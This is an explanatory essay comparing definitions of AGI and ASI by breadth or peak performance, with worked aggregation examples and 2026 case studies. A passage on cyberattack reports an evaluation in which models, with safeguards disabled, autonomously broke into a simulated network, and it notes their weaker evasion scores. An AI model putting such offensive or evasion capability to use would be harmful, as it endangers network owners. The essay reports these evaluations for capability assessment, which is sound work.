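# Defining AGI and ASI by Breadth or by Peak Performance, with the Legg-Hutter Measure as a Reference Scale

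## What AGI and ASI mean, and the terms needed to compare definitions

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that is roughly as capable as a person across most cognitive tasks, which involve thinking rather than physical work. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that is far above human ability across virtually all tasks. Researchers do not agree on whether AGI exists yet. By late 2026 this disagreement had become puzzling, because AI systems were helping to settle problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations.

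The best-known case is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof after months of work with Claude, a language model from Anthropic. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that both the statement and the proof were correct.

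Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, thought the result was amazing but denied that it meant AGI had arrived. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, gave two main reasons. First, a gifted mathematician had steered the whole process, and an AGI would not have needed that guidance. Second, the work relied on Lean and its library Mathlib, which suit a field where a machine can verify answers but offer little to biology, business or robotics. Marcus compared the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, which did not carry over to much else. The first objection may not hold for long. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) mentions an AI run that autonomously found, validated and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux kernel.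 The second objection, that success in mathematics does not carry over to other fields, is harder to answer with another proof, even of a famous problem.

Others had already concluded the opposite. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived' after OpenAI unveils GPT-6*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the same (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*).

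That month, Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* collected conflicting opinions from people who have worked with the term for years. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, holds that AGI arrived with the first large language models, because a system that has mastered language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness thinks a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the entire internet first. Ben Goertzel, who did more than anyone to spread the term AGI, uses Astra and finds that it only does things he could do himself, but faster.

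The disagreement is mostly about which facts about a system matter for the label, not about what the models can do. Marcus accepts the proof, and Agüera y Arcas would presumably accept that early language models were bad at many things. For both of them, much depends on range, meaning how many kinds of task the system can handle and how well it must handle them. Bach's complaint concerns how a system learns, so no list of task scores would settle it.

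### Where the terms came from

The idea of a machine above human level is older than the terms AGI and ASI. The British mathematician Irving John Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good reasoned that since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design machines better than itself. This conclusion depends on the word "all", because it would not follow from knowing only that a machine beat every human at chess.

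According to the AGI researcher Pei Wang, mainstream AI research gave up on general-purpose systems in the 1970s and 1980s and turned to special-purpose solutions for particular problems. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, an introduction updated since its publication, Wang (2007) explains the "G" as a reaction to this change. Many of the researchers who adopted the name AGI used it for the original aim of AI, adding the letter to distinguish that aim from the problem-specific work that had come to be called AI.

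The phrase "artificial general intelligence" was coined at least twice. Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 article on nanotechnology and international security for systems that can reason with general knowledge and can replace human intelligence in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations, but few people noticed. Around 2002, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at or above the human level. Its provisional title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded the laboratory DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel writes in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that he doesn't love the phrase but thought it better than the alternatives. About 40 researchers attended the first AGI workshop in 2006, and a yearly conference began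 in 2008.

The name appealed partly because it echoed the "g factor", or general intelligence, which psychologists infer because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Goertzel also saw a weakness in the word "general", because every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others. No system will be totally general, though some can be more general than others. In a later conference paper, Goertzel gave a formal definition that separated the generality of an intelligence from its degree.

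The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to popularize the term "superintelligence". His book *Superintelligence* (2014) defined it as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". Bostrom's "virtually all" is slightly weaker than Good's "all", since it allows people to stay ahead in a few domains. Both definitions require an intellect to surpass people by a large margin across all or nearly all kinds of thinking.

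Good's "all", the G in AGI and Bostrom's "virtually all" each refer to generality. The level of ability the terms imply has since become less clear. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who now say AGI mean what he would call ASI. Level and generality vary independently. A pocket calculator is far above human level at one narrow task, while the first large language models could try almost anything but were barely articulate.

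### Tasks, profiles and baselines

A *task* is any activity on which we can score a system's performance, such as playing Go, preparing a tax return or proving a theorem. A system's *capability profile* is the list of its scores on many different tasks, before anyone combines them into a single number. A *human baseline* is the human performance we compare a system with, such as that of the median adult, skilled adults or a large team of experts.

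The invented scores below show how the remaining terms work. On each task, 100 stands for the result of the human baseline.

| Task | Go program | General assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Playing Go | 300 | 60 |
| Predicting a protein's shape | 0 | 150 |
| Drafting a contract | 0 | 130 |
| Teaching a child fractions | 0 | 110 |
| Planning a week of deliveries | 0 | 80 |

*Peak performance* is a system's score on the task or domain where it does best. The Go program's peak is 300 and the assistant's is 150. *Breadth* is the share of tasks on which a system scores at or above a stated level. The assistant's breadth is three tasks out of five at a level of 100 and all five at a level of 60, so a claim about breadth is incomplete without the level. The Go program's breadth is one task out of five at any level above zero and up to 300.

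*Jaggedness* is the unevenness of a profile compared with human performance on the same tasks. The assistant's profile is jagged because its scores run from 60 to 150. The human baseline is flat only because the scoring sets people's usual result on every task to 100. Scoring against the assistant's results instead would make the human profile look jagged. Jaggedness is therefore a mismatch between two profiles, and does not by itself show that a machine has an unnatural kind of mind.

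Genewein and colleagues define AGI in a way that current models are not yet general enough to meet, though these models already outperform people in many respects. The researchers conclude that the first AGI will be superhuman at many tasks as soon as it qualifies. An AGI that only matches people at every task is therefore unlikely.

A *threshold* is the score or condition at which a system starts to count as AGI or ASI. It usually has two parts, a level for each task and the number of tasks on which the system must reach it. If the rule is "at least 100 on four of the five tasks", the assistant fails because it reaches 100 on only three. If the level is lowered to 80, the same assistant passes.

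Two real systems have the same kind of profile as the Go program. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. AlphaFold, also from DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Each is superhuman in its own domain, but Genewein and colleagues count neither as ASI because they take superintelligence to be general, which excludes systems that excel in only one domain. Hardly anyone would call AlphaGo a superintelligence, since it cannot even read a sentence, but under a definition based on peak performance alone it would have been one in 2016.

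### Definitions, tests and forecasts

Arguments about AGI often mix definitions, tests and forecasts. A definition states what would count as AGI. A test is a procedure that gives evidence on whether a particular system meets the definition. A forecast is a claim about when some system will meet it.

In 1965, the same year Good defined the ultraintelligent machine, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing "any work a man can do". The forecast failed, but this did not show that "any work a man can do" was a bad description of the goal. Nor did it affect Good's definition, which did not include a date.

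A system can also pass a test of intelligence without meeting a definition of AGI. Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine should count as thinking if a judge, conversing in writing, could not reliably tell it from a person. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges conversed for five minutes with a person and with OpenAI's model GPT-4.5, and they took the model for the human 73% of the time, so it passed. Few people concluded that GPT-4.5 was an AGI, since five minutes of conversation test only a small part of what people can do. Wang makes a related complaint that when people say an AI system "possesses" a capability, they often mean that somebody has demonstrated one instance of it, which is little evidence about most other cases. A single success shows that a score above zero is possible on that task, but estimating breadth requires many tasks and several attempts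 at each.

### Which tasks, compared with whom, combined how

A definition of AGI or ASI must specify which tasks count, which humans serve as the baseline, and how the scores combine to determine whether a system qualifies. Many disputes over whether AGI exists are disputes over one of these choices.

Definitions of AGI differ widely in which tasks they count. OpenAI's goal, which Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, quotes from the company's charter, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This counts paid work such as drafting contracts, but not comforting a friend. Wang distinguishes several readings of the word "general". The popular reading, which favours language models, requires a system to solve every problem that people can solve. A second reading requires it to solve every computable problem, a far larger set. The Legg-Hutter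 score, a formal average over all computable tasks, belongs to this reading. A third requires only that the system can *try* any problem it can represent, with no promise of success. Critics call the popular reading too centred on humans, the computable one unrealistic and the third vague. A fourth, naive reading requires an AGI to solve all problems whatsoever. According to Wang, no AGI research has proposed this as a goal, and the reading is used mainly by people who want to refute it.

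The human baseline matters just as much. Most adults do not know the rules of Go, so a weak program can beat the median adult, and only a comparison with professionals shows what AlphaGo achieved. Genewein and colleagues set AGI at the level of the median human and ASI above groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts. The range between those two levels is enormous. It includes a system that equals a good specialist in every field, which they grant would arguably be a lesser kind of superintelligence. People also improve as their tools and textbooks do, so the baseline changes over time if a definition compares machines with "humans" without giving a date.

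An *aggregation rule* turns a capability profile into one number or verdict. Writers rarely state the rule outright, and instead imply it with words such as "most", "virtually all" and "on average". The choice of rule can reverse a ranking. With the invented scores above, the Go program beats the general assistant 300 to 150 by highest score but loses 60 to 106 by average.

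## Maximum, average and minimum: ways to summarise performance across tasks

Suppose a system has scores s₁, s₂, …, sₙ on n tasks, each on a scale from 0 to 100. The table below lists the usual ways of turning these scores into one number.

| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Maximum | the largest of s₁, …, sₙ |
| Arithmetic mean | (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n |
| Weighted mean | w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ, where the weights w add up to 1 |
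| Power mean with exponent p | ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p) |
| Geometric mean (power mean, p = 0) | (s₁ × … × sₙ)^(1/n) |
| Harmonic mean (power mean, p = −1) | n / (1/s₁ + … + 1/sₙ) |
| Minimum | the smallest of s₁, …, sₙ |
| Coverage at level t | (number of tasks with a score of t or more) / n |

The maximum is the system's peak performance, and coverage is its breadth at a stated level. The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average, and a weighted mean counts some tasks more than others.

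The power mean of a set of scores is the p-th root of the average of their p-th powers. With p = 1, this is the ordinary average. The power mean is undefined at p = 0, but it approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. It approaches the minimum as p falls towards minus infinity and the maximum as p rises towards infinity. Raising p raises the result unless all the scores are equal. The minimum, the means and the maximum therefore belong to one family, in which p controls how much the high scores count.

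*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) calls this setting "compensability", or how far strengths can offset weaknesses. Under the arithmetic mean, ten points gained on one task make up for ten points lost on any other. Under the geometric mean, doubling one score makes up for halving another. Under the minimum, no gain on other tasks makes up for a low worst score. Lowering the exponent makes weaknesses harder to offset but still allows some compensation. Mariani, Ciommi and Recchioni (2024) point out that a power mean is still an average of transformed scores, so strengths can offset weaknesses on the transformed scale.

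### Three systems on five tasks

Three invented systems, each scored on five tasks, show how much the choice between maximum, average and minimum matters. The specialist scores 100 on one task and 5 on the other four. The jagged system scores 99, 95, 90, 80 and 10. The even system scores 60 on everything.

| Rule | Specialist | Jagged system | Even system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 100 | 99 | 60 |
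| Arithmetic mean | 24 | 74.8 | 60 |
| Geometric mean | 9.1 | 58.4 | 60 |
| Harmonic mean | 6.2 | 34.7 | 60 |
| Minimum | 5 | 10 | 60 |
| Coverage at 50 | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| Coverage at 70 | 20% | 80% | 0% |

The jagged system easily beats the even one on the arithmetic mean, but loses on the geometric mean, the harmonic mean and the minimum. Their scores are equal at an exponent of about 0.07. The geometric result is close. If the jagged system's worst score rose from 10 to 12, its geometric mean would be 60.5 and it would win, though its arithmetic mean would rise by only 0.4. The specialist overtakes the even system at an exponent of about 3, and the jagged system only at about 30, where the rule is almost a pure maximum.

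Weights can have the same effect as a lower exponent. If the fifth task gets more than about 38% of the weight and the other four share the rest equally, the even system has the higher weighted arithmetic mean.

Raising the coverage threshold from 50 to 70 cuts the even system's coverage from 100% to zero but leaves the jagged system's at 80%. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to building indices of country performance, notes that counting results above and below a threshold is often criticised because the threshold is arbitrary and the count ignores how far above it a result lies. A country 300% above the mean and one 25% above it can both count as "above average".

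The best exponent depends on how the tasks are related. Suppose the scores are success rates, and the five tasks are steps in one job that fails if any step fails. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the jagged system completes 6.8% of jobs and the even system 7.8%. The geometric mean ranks the systems in the same order because it is also based on the product of the scores. But if the tasks are five unrelated jobs of equal value, the jagged system completes more of them, and the arithmetic mean is the better summary.

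Fourati thinks mental abilities are more like steps in one job. Reasoning relies on working memory and perception constrains abstraction, so a system with no working long-term memory should not count as general, no matter how high its average is. This is plausible for abilities that almost every task draws on, but less convincing for a list of occupations, since a tax adviser can do excellent work without knowing any plumbing.

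Fourati avoids picking a single exponent by averaging the power mean over all exponents from −1 to 1, and has applied this measure to real AI models. The measure gives the specialist about 11, the jagged system about 57 and the even system 60. But the range is still a choice, and it affects the ranking. If it ran from −1 to 2, the jagged system would score highest, at about 64.

People who compare countries have faced the same problem. The United Nations' Human Development Index combines health, education and income. *Recasting Human Development Measures* (Anand, 2018) explains that the 2010 report kept these three dimensions but switched from an arithmetic mean to a geometric mean. A contributor to the New York University Development Research Institute's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010) agreed that the old index had been wrong to treat the dimensions as perfect substitutes.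 The contributor then applied both formulas to the same data and found that the new one produced substantially lower scores for many countries in Sub-Saharan Africa.

### Changing the list of tasks

An average also depends on how the evaluator divides activities into tasks. Suppose the evaluator splits the fifth task into ten near-copies, and each system gets its old score on all ten. With fourteen tasks instead of five, the jagged system's arithmetic mean drops from 74.8 to 33.1, although the system has not changed. Splitting the system's best task instead raises the mean to 90.4. The minimum stays at 10 in both cases. Real near-copies would give slightly different scores, and the lowest of ten noisy results tends to be lower than a single result, so splitting a task can also slightly lower the minimum.

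Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) argued in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* that adding redundant copies of a task should make no difference to an evaluation. They proposed Nash averaging, which weights tasks through an imaginary game. One player chooses a mix of AI systems to get a high score, and the opponent chooses a mix of tasks to keep the score low. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own mix. Each system's final score is its average under the opponent's equilibrium weights. Ten copies of a task share the weight that one task would have had.

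If several equilibria exist, the method uses the one that spreads the weight most evenly. With the three invented systems, the opponent would shift weight onto the fifth task until the jagged system's average fell to 60, the same as the even system's.

Balduzzi and colleagues applied Nash averaging to published results for 54 Atari games. The 20 agents included a human player and the leading game-playing programs of the time. Researchers had reported that programs outperformed people on this collection, but under Nash averaging the human tied with the best of the programs. Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that the collection contained too many games that suited the programs and too few that tested specifically human skills.

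The method has drawbacks, some of which its inventors acknowledge. A small change in the scores can make the equilibrium jump, and the evaluator loses control over which tasks matter. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) expands on the loss of control. If copies of a task make no difference, an evaluator cannot use them to give an important task more weight, and the ranking may depend on just a few tasks even when there is plenty of data. Stating the weights openly would be a clearer way to keep that control than adding copies.

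Overlap between tasks remains a practical problem. According to *Deviation Ratings* (2025), it now matters for language models too, because they have to respond correctly to a wide variety of prompts, and different tests may measure some of the same skills.

Adding copies of a task doesn't change the minimum, but adding a faulty task can distort it. Suppose the evaluator adds a sixth task with a faulty answer key, so that every system scores 0 on it. All three minimums fall to 0 and no longer distinguish the systems. The arithmetic means fall by a sixth, to 20, 62.3 and 50, but stay in the same order. Fourati also criticises the minimum as a poor measure of progress because it changes only when the worst score improves.

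A single zero also reduces the geometric and harmonic means to zero. Fourati prevents this by replacing zeros with a tiny positive number, but the result depends heavily on the number chosen. On the six tasks, the jagged system's geometric mean is 3.0 if the replacement is 0.000001 and 29.6 if it is 1, even though hardly anyone would care about the difference between scores of 0.000001 and 1 on a 100-point scale.

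### Percentiles and uneven people

Combining scores makes sense only if they are comparable, so that 60 points at Go mean about as much as 60 points at drafting contracts. The OECD handbook therefore recommends that index builders put their data on a common scale first. One option is the percentile rank, the percentage of a comparison group that a person or system outperforms. Percentile ranks are easy to understand, but they don't show how large the differences in performance are.

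Suppose two people take two tests whose scores follow a bell curve. Ana is at the 50th percentile on one test and the 99th on the other, while Ben is at the 75th on both. Ben's average percentile is slightly higher, at 75 to Ana's 74.5. But Ana is well ahead when scores are measured in standard deviations, a unit based on how far scores typically lie from the mean. She averages about 1.2 above the mean, and Ben about 0.7. The two measures disagree because large differences in score near the top of the curve change the percentile by only a few points.

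A low percentile is also less unusual in a set of tests than on a single test, because each added test is another chance to score low. By definition, about 9% of people score at or below the 9th percentile on any single test. In *Cognitive weaknesses or impairments on the NIH toolbox cognition battery*, Cook, Iverson and Karr (2025) studied scores on five tests from 1,269 children and teenagers who had no known condition likely to affect their thinking, and found that 29.1% had at least one score that low. If the tests had been unrelated, the expected figure would have been about 38%, so the tendency to do well or badly on all the tests reduced the share only somewhat. Even among those with above-average vocabulary and reading, 20.1% had at least one such score.

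Adults are uneven as well. In *Intraindividual Variability in Executive Function Performance in Healthy Adults*, Buczylowska and Petermann (2018) analysed the results of 444 healthy people in Germany on six tests of planning, judgment, verbal fluency and related skills. After adjustment for age, 53% of participants scored more than one standard deviation below average on at least one test. For 58%, the gap between best and worst result was more than two standard deviations. Only 4% had a gap of one standard deviation or less.

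This is a problem for any definition of AGI that requires a system to match the median adult on every task, because most adults would not meet that standard. If five abilities were unrelated, only one person in 32 would reach the median on all of them. A fairer version would compare the system's worst score with people's worst scores. Some of the low scores in these two studies are probably due to chance, but the studies covered only a few short tests. Human profiles would surely look far more uneven across a range of tasks that included surgery, songwriting and Go.

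### Separating generality from capability

None of the rules above accounts for task difficulty. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, show why this matters with two imaginary agents, A and B. Both average 0.625 on six tasks, each with four pass-or-fail items. Agent A passes at least one item on every task, while B fails every item on two tasks, so A has the higher minimum and the steadier task scores.

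Sorting the 24 items by difficulty shows that B is reliable on easy items and gets worse as they become harder. A passes some items and fails others at every level of difficulty, and it fails every item from one of the four subject areas. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call an agent fully general if it can do all tasks up to some level of difficulty, and B comes closer to this than A does.

Their metric needs a table of results, with a row for each agent and a column for each item, and a difficulty h for every item. The difficulty can come from the item itself, such as the size of a maze, or from how well other agents did on it. The calculation then has four steps:

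1. For each difficulty h, average the agent's results on items of that difficulty. This gives a curve ψ(h) with values between 0 and 1.
2. Take the area under the curve, Ψ = ∫ψ(h)dh. This is the agent's *capability*, which here has the technical meaning of how far up the difficulty scale the agent gets.
3. Compute M = ∫hψ(h)dh, which is larger when more of the successes are on hard items.
4. Compute the *spread*, S = √(2M − Ψ²). *Generality* is 1/S.

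Three simple agents, facing items with difficulties from 0 to 10, show what these quantities mean.

| Agent | Capability Ψ | M | Spread S | Generality 1/S | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing above | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | infinite | +1 |
| Solves half the items at every difficulty | 5 | 25 | 5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Solves nothing up to difficulty 5 and everything above | 5 | 37.5 | 7.1 | 0.14 | −1 |

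All three have the same capability and differ only in where their successes lie. The last column puts generality on a scale from −1 to +1, which makes tests with different ranges of difficulty comparable. An agent that solved every trivial item and nothing else would also get +1. A definition of AGI based on this metric would therefore need a minimum capability as well as a minimum generality.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the metric to people, other animals and AI systems. Mean normalised generality ranged from 0.28 for ten rats in an odour-memory test to 0.91 for humans, chimpanzees and orangutans on a set of primate tests. Among 496 people who attempted 23 mazes, the mean was 0.31, and about 13% scored below zero because they failed more on easy mazes than on hard ones.

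Capability and generality did sometimes diverge. In one test, 48 people and 12 computer programs had to continue series of letters or fill gaps in them. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions had high capability but were less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series of the kind they were built for, but missed simple series that followed other patterns.

The researchers also asked whether more capable agents tend to be less general, adapting the psychologist Charles Spearman's hypothesis that general ability explains less of the variation among able people than among less able ones. They found little support for it. In ten of 13 analyses, the correlation between capability and normalised generality was positive, though often close to zero. The highest, 0.92, came from an object-recognition test, and the researchers warn that the test's design may have caused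 the correlation. Many of the tests covered only one kind of puzzle, so they measured consistency within a narrow area and cannot show whether a system that gets better at mathematics must get worse at other things.

The results also depend on how the evaluator measures difficulty. The most negative correlation, −0.32, came from 419 programs that sorted iris flowers into species. A flower counted as difficult if many of the flowers most similar to it belonged to other species. When the researchers instead measured difficulty by how many conditions a decision tree needed to identify the flower, the correlation for the same task became +0.11.

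Applying the metric to AGI would require a single scale of difficulty for tasks as different as playing Go, drafting contracts and teaching fractions. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest that a universal measure of difficulty may be possible, but leave it to future research. Until one exists, the evaluator has to decide which tasks count as easy. A program that multiplies huge numbers but cannot recognise a chair looks much less general on a scale based on what is easy for people than on one based on what is easy for computers.

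## When peak performance matters more than breadth, and when it does not

Neither a high average nor a high generality score guarantees that a system will change much in the world. A system that fails at many things could still have enormous effects if one thing it does well matters enough. This is the main argument for paying attention to peak performance:

1. Very high ability in a single domain can have large effects.
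2. AI research, cyberattack and mathematics are domains of this kind.
3. An AI system can reach that level in one of them while remaining weak at many other tasks.
4. So the effects may arrive before any system meets a breadth-based threshold for AGI or ASI.

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), all at Google DeepMind, accept a version of this argument in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*. They think highly jagged systems could transform society long before reaching AGI. One of their examples is a sudden jump in the ability to find software flaws, which could endanger power grids or banks before defenders had time to adapt.

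The essay *On Jaggedness* (2026) suggests that best-case performance matters most when one success is enough. A single correct proof settles an open problem, however many attempts failed before it, and an attacker needs only one way into a network. Peak performance in AI research matters for a different reason. Better AI can help build still better AI, so a peak in this domain could eventually raise scores in all the others.

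A peak can also become more important without getting higher, because reaching it becomes cheaper. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $15,000 in eight years. Many people could then do every week what only a government or a giant company can afford to do once today.

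### Mathematics and cyberattack

The mathematical results of 2026 leave little doubt that AI can reach extraordinary peak performance. The Riemann hypothesis is the best-known example, and Genewein and colleagues list others. One is a proof that a solution to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid motion, can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. AI also produced a Lean proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark.

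These results are weaker evidence that mathematics is a decisive domain for people outside mathematics. They have transformed mathematical research, but a proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not by itself cure a disease or shut down a power station. Most practical uses of new mathematics need further work by engineers or scientists.

These peaks also did not come from narrow systems like AlphaGo. OpenAI describes the same model, GPT-6 Astra, as the leading model for browsing, software engineering and professional work. Broad competence may therefore follow the first dramatic peaks sooner than the argument implies, although a model can outperform all its rivals at a task and still do it worse than a person.

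Cyberattack is a better example of a domain with direct effects. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) described a test on a simulated company network. The institute spent five months building the network with the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike the institute's earlier simulations, it had no planted route for an attacker to find.

GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier simulations.

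The institute said the results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber capability. The threshold for this rating covers only that domain, so a model's skill at unrelated tasks, such as teaching fractions, is irrelevant. Under OpenAI's framework, a model qualifies if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

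Parts of the test were easier than a real attack would be. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The missing security team matters because the model may be weak at staying hidden. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a September evaluation by a security company, gave that model 100% for simulated network attacks and 100% for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but only 52% for evasion. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 51% for evasion, so that ability had hardly improved while the others had. Even within cyberattack, an area of peak performance, a model's ability can be uneven across the steps involved.

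### AI that speeds up AI research

The evidence on AI research comes mostly from one company. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent a small team to Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

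Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. METR's central estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that the 1.4 figure may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

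METR tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers.

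Anthropic's statements changed quickly. In August it published a document saying that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 on one indicator from figures in a private version of the same document. The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause.

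In early November, Anthropic said in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that Anthropic had already crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to say it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current models.

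This is the best support for the claim that effects can arrive before breadth. The finding that AI was speeding up research did not depend on whether Claude was an AGI. METR (2026) had similarly objected in May that the argument in an earlier Anthropic risk report overlooked the possibility of large acceleration before AI could fully automate the research. A threshold set at full automation would have been reached too late to warn of this speed-up.

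### Why the weakest step can limit output

The opposing argument is that most valuable work has many steps, and the weakest one limits the result. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer built this idea into a model of production named after the O-ring, a rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 even though thousands of other parts had worked. In the simplest version of the model, output is the product of how well workers perform each task, so a very low score on one task sharply reduces output.

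Suppose a job has five steps and succeeds only if every step does. A person has a 90% chance of success at each step. An AI system has a 99% chance at four of them and a 30% chance at the fifth. The outcomes of the steps are independent.

| Who does the work | Calculation | Chance that the job succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0.9⁵ | 59% |
| AI alone | 0.99⁴ × 0.3 | 29% |
| AI alone, after its four strong steps become perfect | 1⁴ × 0.3 | 30% |
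| AI alone, after its success at the weak step doubles | 0.99⁴ × 0.6 | 58% |
| AI does four steps and the person does the fifth | 0.99⁴ × 0.9 | 86% |

Raising the AI's peaks achieves almost nothing, while doubling its success at the weak step doubles its success at the whole job. The last row is the reply to the weak-link argument. If people can separate the steps and give each one to whoever does it best, the AI's weak step does little harm. *On Jaggedness* uses this version of the model to argue that high jaggedness can even be good for the economy if dividing the work is cheap.

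Some steps are hard to separate. Suppose the AI's weak step is so entangled with one of its strong ones that the same worker has to do both. The person then takes two steps and the AI three, and the chance of success falls from 86% to 79%. If one worker has to do all five steps, it should be the person, and the AI adds nothing even though it is better at four of them.

The division also requires people to know where the AI is weak. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) notes that a model can be very good on average yet hard to use productively, because a small change in a question can turn a correct answer into a confident mistake. A manager who cannot predict the mistakes has to check everything, and checking becomes the slow step.

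### Evidence of bottlenecks

In software development, review is one place where work is likely to pile up. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding about SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems that uses automated tests to check solutions. The software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the passing solutions written by recent AI agents, so people still had to check the code and fix or refuse much of it.

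AI's results in mathematics have been dramatic partly because they are easy to check. A computer can check a formal proof, whereas a proposed drug still has to be tested on cells, animals and people.

Bottlenecks can reduce the effect of a peak without removing it. Cotra's analysis of Anthropic, for example, treats AI progress as the product of the computing power used in training and the efficiency of the software. If each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, and computing power keeps growing at the old rate, doubling the total from two units to four requires three units from software, three times as much as before. If software had supplied two-thirds of the earlier progress, it would need to contribute 2.5 times as much.

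Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so faster thinking alone doesn't produce proportionally faster software progress. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental computing power matter equally, and that software progress depends on the square root of their product. Tripling software progress with the same computing power then requires nine times as much effective labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra puts the initial requirement at four to nine times, rising to perhaps ten once the easiest ideas have been found. Anthropic staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times.

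If Cotra is right, the bottleneck is tight enough that making researchers ten times faster only doubles the rate of progress. That is still a very large effect at a leading AI company. But the calculation depends on the square-root rule, and if the bottleneck is tighter than that rule assumes, the speedup would be much smaller.

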